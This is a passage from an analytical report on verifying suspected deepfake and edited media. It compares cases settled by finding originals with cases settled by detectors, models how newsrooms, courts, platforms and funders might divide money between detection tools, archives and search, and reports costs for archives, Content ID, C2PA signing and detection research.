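DW reports no detector result, and a finding of no edits would have convinced few doubters, because a detector can miss an edit and a crop leaves no painted pixels to find. The second camera showed where Trump had stood, which was the question at issue.

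The day after the slowed Pelosi clip appeared in 2019, Trump tweeted an unflattering Fox Business compilation of moments when she stumbled over her words. Her deputy chief of staff called it "doctored", which was easy to believe because the slowed clip had gone viral that week. Valverde compared the compilation with other journalists' footage and found that nobody had manipulated her voice. Only a comparison could have shown that the stumbles were selected rather than faked.

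### What settled each case

The time in this table runs from the misleading or disputed post to the published answer.

| Case | Best reference | What settled it | Time | Detector results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidel's shadow, 2026 | Photo in a 2016 gallery | The gallery photo | Under a month, though the fake dates from 2021 or earlier | None |
| Harp's smile, 2026 | News photo of the same moment | Overlay of the two pictures | 1 day | Hive 99.9%; watermark found |
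| Pelosi's speech, 2019 | C-SPAN recording | Comparison of the two versions | About 1 day | None; experts examined both versions |
| Levy Armstrong's arrest, 2026 | Photo posted 33 minutes earlier | Overlay, then the White House's reply | Under 5 hours | None |
| Princess of Wales, 2024 | None released | Visible errors, then her admission | Same day for the agencies, next day for the admission | None; experts doubted AI generation |
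| Westbrook drugs, 2025 | The police's own photo | Police compared and released it | About 42 hours | None |
| *Puloka*, 2024 | Bystander's phone video | The AI method lacked expert acceptance | Set by the court's calendar | None; the defence disclosed the AI |
| Merz and Epstein, 2026 | None | Watermark, and numbers that matched no record | 3 days, or 2 months from the first copies | Watermark found |
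| Veiled security agent, 2026 | None | Watermark | 2 days | Hive 99.2%; watermark found |
| Spain's trophy photo, 2026 | Reuters photo from another angle | That photo and videos of the ceremony | Within 2 days | None |

### Why these cases can't give success rates

Comparison settled about half of the cases in the table, but that share is not an estimate of how often it settles disputes in general, because the cases were chosen to fill the four groups. Someone looking for four fakes with a findable original would find them whether originals turn up for 90% of suspect files or for 2%.

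Choosing from a longer list of published checks wouldn't fix this, because fact-checkers often leave out failed searches and unresolved cases. They also tend to check claims about famous people, whose speeches and appearances the press photographs and records. C-SPAN recorded Pelosi's speech, but a schoolteacher whose voice somebody has cloned will rarely have a similar recording.

Published cases probably overrepresent clumsy edits, because fakes that nobody suspects never reach a fact-checker. Commenters in Westbrook noticed that the photo had been altered because ChatGPT had garbled the text on the packaging. If the software had removed the same items but kept the text legible, the officer might never have had a reason to show his captain the original.

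The detector results in these cases are even less informative. Every score reported above, from 87% to 99.9%, agreed with the verdict, but mediocre tools would produce the same record if checkers mentioned only the ones that flagged a file. If four tools each catch 60% of fakes and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one flags a given fake is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Nearly every article could then quote a correct detector result. Where a score contributed to the verdict, as it may have in the case of the veiled agent, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the detector works.

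The times are similarly unreliable as a measure of effort, because they depend on when someone noticed a claim and decided to check it. That happened hours after the post in the Levy Armstrong case and years after it in the Weidel case.

A newsroom could get much better figures by logging every suspect file it received over, say, three months. It would run the same searches and detectors on each file and record every result, including those for files it never resolved. It should judge the detectors only on files whose status it had established in some other way. The log would give the share of files settled but not the source recall, because nobody would know how many of the unsettled files had an original somewhere. Measuring recall requires files whose originals are known in advance, as in EVID-Bench, and these always differ somewhat from the files people send in.

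## Dividing money between detection and preservation

A newsroom that kept such a log could use it to decide what to pay for. It can spend money on keeping more originals, finding them more often, comparing files more carefully, or judging files better when no original turns up. A simple formula estimates the share of correct verdicts, V:

V = c·r·a + (1 − c·r)·b

Here c is coverage, r is source recall, and a is the accuracy of comparison when the checker has the original. b is the accuracy of whatever the checker uses without the original, such as a blind detector or known recordings of the speaker.

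Suppose c is 0.5, r is 0.6, a is 0.95 and b is 0.70. Of 100 suspect files, 50 have a surviving original and the search finds 30 of them. On average, comparison gives the right verdict on 28.5 of those 30, and the fallback gives it on 49 of the other 70, so V is 77.5%. These values are illustrative, but r and b are informed by test results. The best AI model found 60% of the originals on EVID-Bench, and the best commercial detectors classified 78% to 89% of the files from 2024 correctly. The lower value of 0.70 for b allows for poorer copies and newer generators.

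| What improves | c | r | b | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 77.5% |
| Detector | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 84.5% |
| Search | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 81.25% |
| Preservation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 82.0% |
| Preservation and search | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 88.0% |
| All of these | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 90.8% |

### When each investment wins

Raising detector accuracy by 10 points adds 7 points to V, because 70 of the 100 files depend on the detector. Raising recall by 30 points adds only 3.75, because it allows comparison for just 15 more files, and comparison is only 25 points more accurate than the detector. Even a search that found every surviving original would raise V only to 82.5%, less than the better detector would.

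Preservation and search are more useful together, though, since money spent on an archive is mostly wasted if nobody can search it. Better preservation alone adds 4.5 points and better search alone adds 3.75, but together they add 10.5, because the better search also finds the extra originals.

At the starting values, one point of detector accuracy adds as much to V as 5.6 points of recall or 4.7 points of coverage. Spending on originals is therefore the better choice only if each point costs much less or the gains last longer. Better search can be very cheap. A newsroom that used only Google Lens, which found 26% of the originals on EVID-Bench, could add about 4 points to V by switching to an AI model that found 60%.

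Preservation is usually the better investment because its benefits last longer. Suppose a detector upgrade and an archive project cost the same. The upgrade adds 7 correct verdicts per 100 files in its first year, but new generators halve that benefit every year. The archive adds nothing in the first year, 3.5 in the second, while the collection is small, and 10.5 a year after that. Adding up the yearly gains, the detector leads by 10.5 to 3.5 after two years, but the archive leads by 14 to 12.25 after three. The archive's lead keeps growing as long as somebody pays to run it.

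Originals also protect a checker when detectors get worse. If new generators lowered b from 0.70 to 0.55, a checker with the starting values would lose 10.5 points, while one with coverage of 0.8 and recall of 0.9 would lose 4.2.

However, spending on preservation cannot produce an original for a wholly generated scene. If only two-thirds of suspect files ever had an original, as in ImageWhisperer's sample, V would reach 85% at a recall of 0.9 even if every original survived. That is barely higher than with the improved detector alone.

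### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a search returns the true original or nothing. Suppose that for 5 of the 50 files without an original, the search returns a planted or unrelated file that fools the checker. The fallback would have judged about 70% of those files correctly, so V drops by 3.5 points. This nearly cancels the gain from raising recall to 0.9, so a newsroom that buys better search also needs time to check the results.

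The calculation also overstates how much detectors help with miscaptioned footage. If 20 of the 70 fallback files are genuine clips with a false date, ten more points of accuracy on the other 50 would add 5 points to V, not 7.

A detector gives its answer in seconds, while journalists took about a day to expose the slowed Pelosi clip. If an editor values a verdict half as much when it arrives a day late, comparison's score of 0.95 falls to 0.475, below the detector's 0.70.

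Comparison with an original lets a newsroom show readers what somebody changed. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on a workshop with journalists, describes reporters who had no use for a 70% confidence rating, because readers want a yes or no and the reporters often couldn't explain the number. They are partly mistaken to want a binary answer, since hiding a detector's uncertainty wouldn't make it more accurate. But they are right that a score is of little use in an article.

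V also gives every error the same weight, although a newsroom may care more about some than others. In July 2026 detection tools caught a fake photo of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support, thanks to its watermark. His office then released a genuine photo. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was real. Someone trying to prove that a photo is real needs the camera file or a second photographer, and money for better detectors does little to help.

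Finally, the formula requires a verdict on every file. A fact-checker can publish "unproven" instead, which is often the best use of a weak detector result.

### What archives cost

The Internet Archive runs on $25 million to $30 million a year, according to DSHR's Blog's *Internet Archive's Storage* (2026), and Techstrong TV's *Knowledge and culture retained for all by the Internet Archive* gives $30 million. That pays for books, music, software and web pages. It also pays for broadcast news programmes, which are unusually useful for verifying public speeches. Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, counts 3.3 million of them.

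Storage itself is cheap. DSHR's Blog estimates that writing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to Amazon's cold storage, keeping it for ten years and reading it back once costs just under $160,000. A camera that records 100 megabits a second produces 45 gigabytes an hour, so keeping an hour of footage for a decade costs about $7 a copy. Three copies of 100 hours would cost about $2,200. Cold storage suits sealed originals that people rarely open, but an archive that checkers search every day would cost more.

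Staff are probably the larger expense. DSHR's Blog argues that an item missing from the Internet Archive is far more likely never to have been collected than to have been lost, and that spending more on preventing losses leaves less for collecting. This seems right for a huge collection that already has several copies of everything. Someone who holds the only copy of a witness's video should still buy a second disk first.

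Human rights archives have much less money. HURIDOCS is a Geneva organisation that builds databases for human rights groups. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists 400 databases and 1.7 million records. Its *Audited accounts 2024* show about 1.4 million Swiss francs in grants that year and a loss, as in 2023. The grants come to less than one franc per record, but the groups that collect the records pay their own costs, and many records may be documents instead of recordings.

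The Syrian Archive's filing with IATI lists 2025 project budgets of about £128,000 and €11,000. These are only the projects in that registry, so the organisation's full budget may be much larger. No archive seems to publish the cost of collecting and documenting one original, which would be the most helpful figure here.

### What search costs

The best-documented matching system is Content ID, which YouTube uses to find copyrighted material by comparing every new video with reference files supplied by rights holders. Google had spent $60 million on it by 2016 and $100 million by 2018, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Has Paid Out More Than $3 Billion To Copyright Holders* (2018). That is roughly $20 million a year between 2016 and 2018, so running costs remained substantial after Google had built the system. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* now puts the company's total investment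 in rights management tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

Content ID made over 2.2 billion claims in 2024, and only 4,564 rights holders were actively using it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automatic claims in the second half of 2023. The low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because many people don't dispute wrong claims and some dispute correct ones.

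A news equivalent of Content ID would be smaller and could be cheaper, but it would lack the advertising revenue that Content ID generates, which had brought rights holders $3 billion by 2018. Showing that a minister's speech came from last year earns no advertising revenue. There seems to be no published budget for a shared, searchable index of news originals.

Small organisations can rent parts of such a system. IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists* lists Meedan Check, which groups similar tips and lets several newsrooms work on them together, at $400 a month plus a $150 activation fee, or $4,950 for the first year. That is about a quarter of a $20,000 budget. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 14.2% of organisations had $20,000 or less to spend in 2025, and nearly three-quarters had less than $500,000.

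### What signing costs

Much of what is needed to sign files is free. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Membership* page offers free open-source tools for creating and checking Content Credentials. *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, from the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes a free certificate with up to 10,000 timestamps. A photo desk that signed 50 pictures a day would use those up in 200 days. SSL.com also sells a premium tier, so the offer is partly marketing.

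DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, warns that a production signing service must pass a technical and security evaluation and complete legal onboarding before anyone in the official system will trust its signatures. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises adopters to choose products that have already passed, which moves this cost to the supplier.

Even then, the newsroom's other software may remove the manifest. At one news organisation that Schellmann and colleagues describe, the program that imported photos stripped the data until the vendor agreed to fix it. The organisation then moved its archive to a cloud system, and staff had to test everything again. Its publishing software still doesn't support the standard, so readers never receive the manifests. The organisation did not say how much this work cost, and no other newsroom seems to have published a figure.

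Signing is hard to place in the formula because it can raise different terms. A manifest that names the photographer raises r by helping a checker find the original, while a generator's watermark raises b by improving the fallback.

### What detectors cost

Most public figures for detection spending come from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its Media Forensics programme received $17.5 million in the 2019 financial year and $5.3 million in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). *Deep Fakes and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports that DARPA requested $18 million for the successor programme, Semantic Forensics, for 2024, which was $4 million less than it received for 2023. The 2023 budget was therefore about $22 million, nearly as much as the Internet Archive spends on everything in a year.

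These are research budgets and don't show what it costs to keep a working detector up to date. No detection company seems to publish that cost. It must recur, because retraining on current fakes restored much of the accuracy that older detectors had lost on the 2024 collection, and the next generators will require more retraining.

Public funding often ends just as the tools begin to need upkeep. DARPA has passed work on to the Digital Safety Research Institute, through an agreement described in DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), and to the company Aptima, through a contract to bring the tools to market. In Europe, the EU-funded project vera.ai ended in late 2025 after just over three years. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* reports that the project's 14 partners built or improved 23 tools, most of which will stay free for the foreseeable future. One is the Verification Plugin,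 which more than 160,000 people a week were using in early 2026. DW Innovation gives no budget for the project or for maintaining the tools.

### The arguments over funding

Detection companies argue that a checker usually won't have the original. Reality Defender, which sells detection software, points out in *Deepfake Detection* that originals and their metadata quickly get lost, and concludes that software should judge the suspect file itself. Its point about missing originals is a good one, since the fallback handles 70% of files in the starting example. But the company wrongly claims that provenance checks need an unaltered version of the file for comparison. Checking a signature doesn't require one.

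Resemble AI's *Press Access Tier* offers qualifying publications free detection. Its main example is the White House's altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which The New York Times checked with the company's tool. The example is weaker evidence for detection than it seems, because the Times also had the unaltered photo from the Homeland Security Secretary's account.

Those who favour provenance expect detectors to fall further behind generators. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that some analysts foresaw a "cat-and-mouse game" in which developers quickly update generators to defeat each new detector, so platforms would also need to label or authenticate media. DARPA called purely statistical detection "insufficient" in its 2025 budget request, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. DARPA's answer was detectors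 that look for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, but better generators will probably make fewer of those errors too.

Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* reports the view of Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, that signing genuine material matters more as AI content becomes common. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in C2PA's success. Its position is moderate, though, since Young and colleagues assess the weaknesses of signing at length and Young says no single method is enough. The main gap in the argument is that most footage is unsigned, some of it on purpose. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that news organisations send some photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't sign, because the signing data could help a government track the photographers.

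Human rights groups mostly want tools they can afford and understand. WITNESS, which trains people to document abuses on video, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers with forensic experts. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak draw on the Force's cases to list obstacles such as paywalls, tools that require programming, and detectors that can't process local languages. They also note that cheap tools tend to become expensive once many people rely on them, which is a reason to be careful with free press tiers and free certificates.

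The best case for funding detection comes from media that can't be compared with an original. A reverse search doesn't help with a fabricated phone call, and a checker can't compare a little-known person with recordings that don't exist, as happened with a local journalist in Venezuela. Nearly every correct verdict in such cases comes from blind detection.

Fact-checkers' survey answers suggest they need money and people more than software. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 89.1% named funding among their biggest challenges, 37.2% staffing or expertise, and 30.7% access to technology. Nearly half called deepfakes a major challenge. Training looks worthwhile, since Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, found that professional investigators consistently outperformed six free tools on images. But because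 the investigators were professionals, the result doesn't show how much a short course would help a reporter.

Platforms need software that can screen uploads automatically. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) quotes YouTube as wanting scalable technology together with clear laws such as the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on takedown requests for AI likenesses. YouTube's own tool compares uploads with a reference. The company explains that participants supply a government ID and a short video of their face, and the software looks for that face in other people's videos. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) announces the tool's extension to celebrities without channels. The tool protects only people who enrol, and they have to request removals themselves. Schellmann and colleagues argue that platforms earn money from attention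 whether a video is true or not, and act mainly when advertisers or regulators press them.

### Choices for different institutions

A newsroom should probably start by preserving its own originals, because storage costs so little and nobody else may have them. Staff time for searching and training is probably a better buy after that than a second detector subscription. The newsroom still needs one good detector or a free expert service for audio and for scenes with no source. Choosing a tool is hard because the university hasn't independently tested all those in the guide that accompanies the Princeton report, according to Chen, who compiled it. Newsrooms could share that work. Schellmann and colleagues propose a joint clearinghouse that keeps testing tools, much as wire services once pooled reporting. This would suit small fact-checkers best, and 58.4% of those in the survey already collaborate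 with other organisations at least monthly.

A court has more time, and it can often order someone to hand over a camera file. If that raised coverage to 0.8 and recall to 0.95, comparison would handle 76% of files. Ten more points of detector accuracy would add only 2.4 points to V, about the same as raising comparison accuracy from 95% to 98%. Courts should therefore spend on secure storage and on examiners who compare files well, including for defendants who can't pay for an examiner. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim, so the judge can exclude a doubtful file instead of guessing whether it is real.

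V is the wrong measure for a platform because, if 1% of uploads are fake, a program that approves everything is right 99% of the time. The platform needs a very low false positive rate, so it should first match uploads against known fakes and enrolled references, then use blind detectors to choose files for people to review. It should also stop removing manifests from uploads, which probably costs much less than building another Content ID, although no platform has published a figure.

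A public funder should pay for work that no one else will fund. Banks and large companies will probably go on buying detectors, but hardly anyone will pay to keep a local council's recordings for twenty years. Archives need long-term funding, which fact-checkers are badly placed to provide, since 56.9% of those surveyed got at least half their income from a single source. The funder should make an exception for maintaining free detection tools, especially for languages that companies neglect.

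Before settling on a split, the funder could pay several newsrooms to log 500 suspect files and use the log to estimate the share that comparison settled, c times r, to within about four percentage points. If that share is 30%, a ten-point gain in detector accuracy would raise overall accuracy by 7 points, and if it is 70%, by 3 points. To choose between funding archives and funding search, the funder would also have to ask broadcasters and photo agencies whether they held any of the originals that the newsrooms failed to find.
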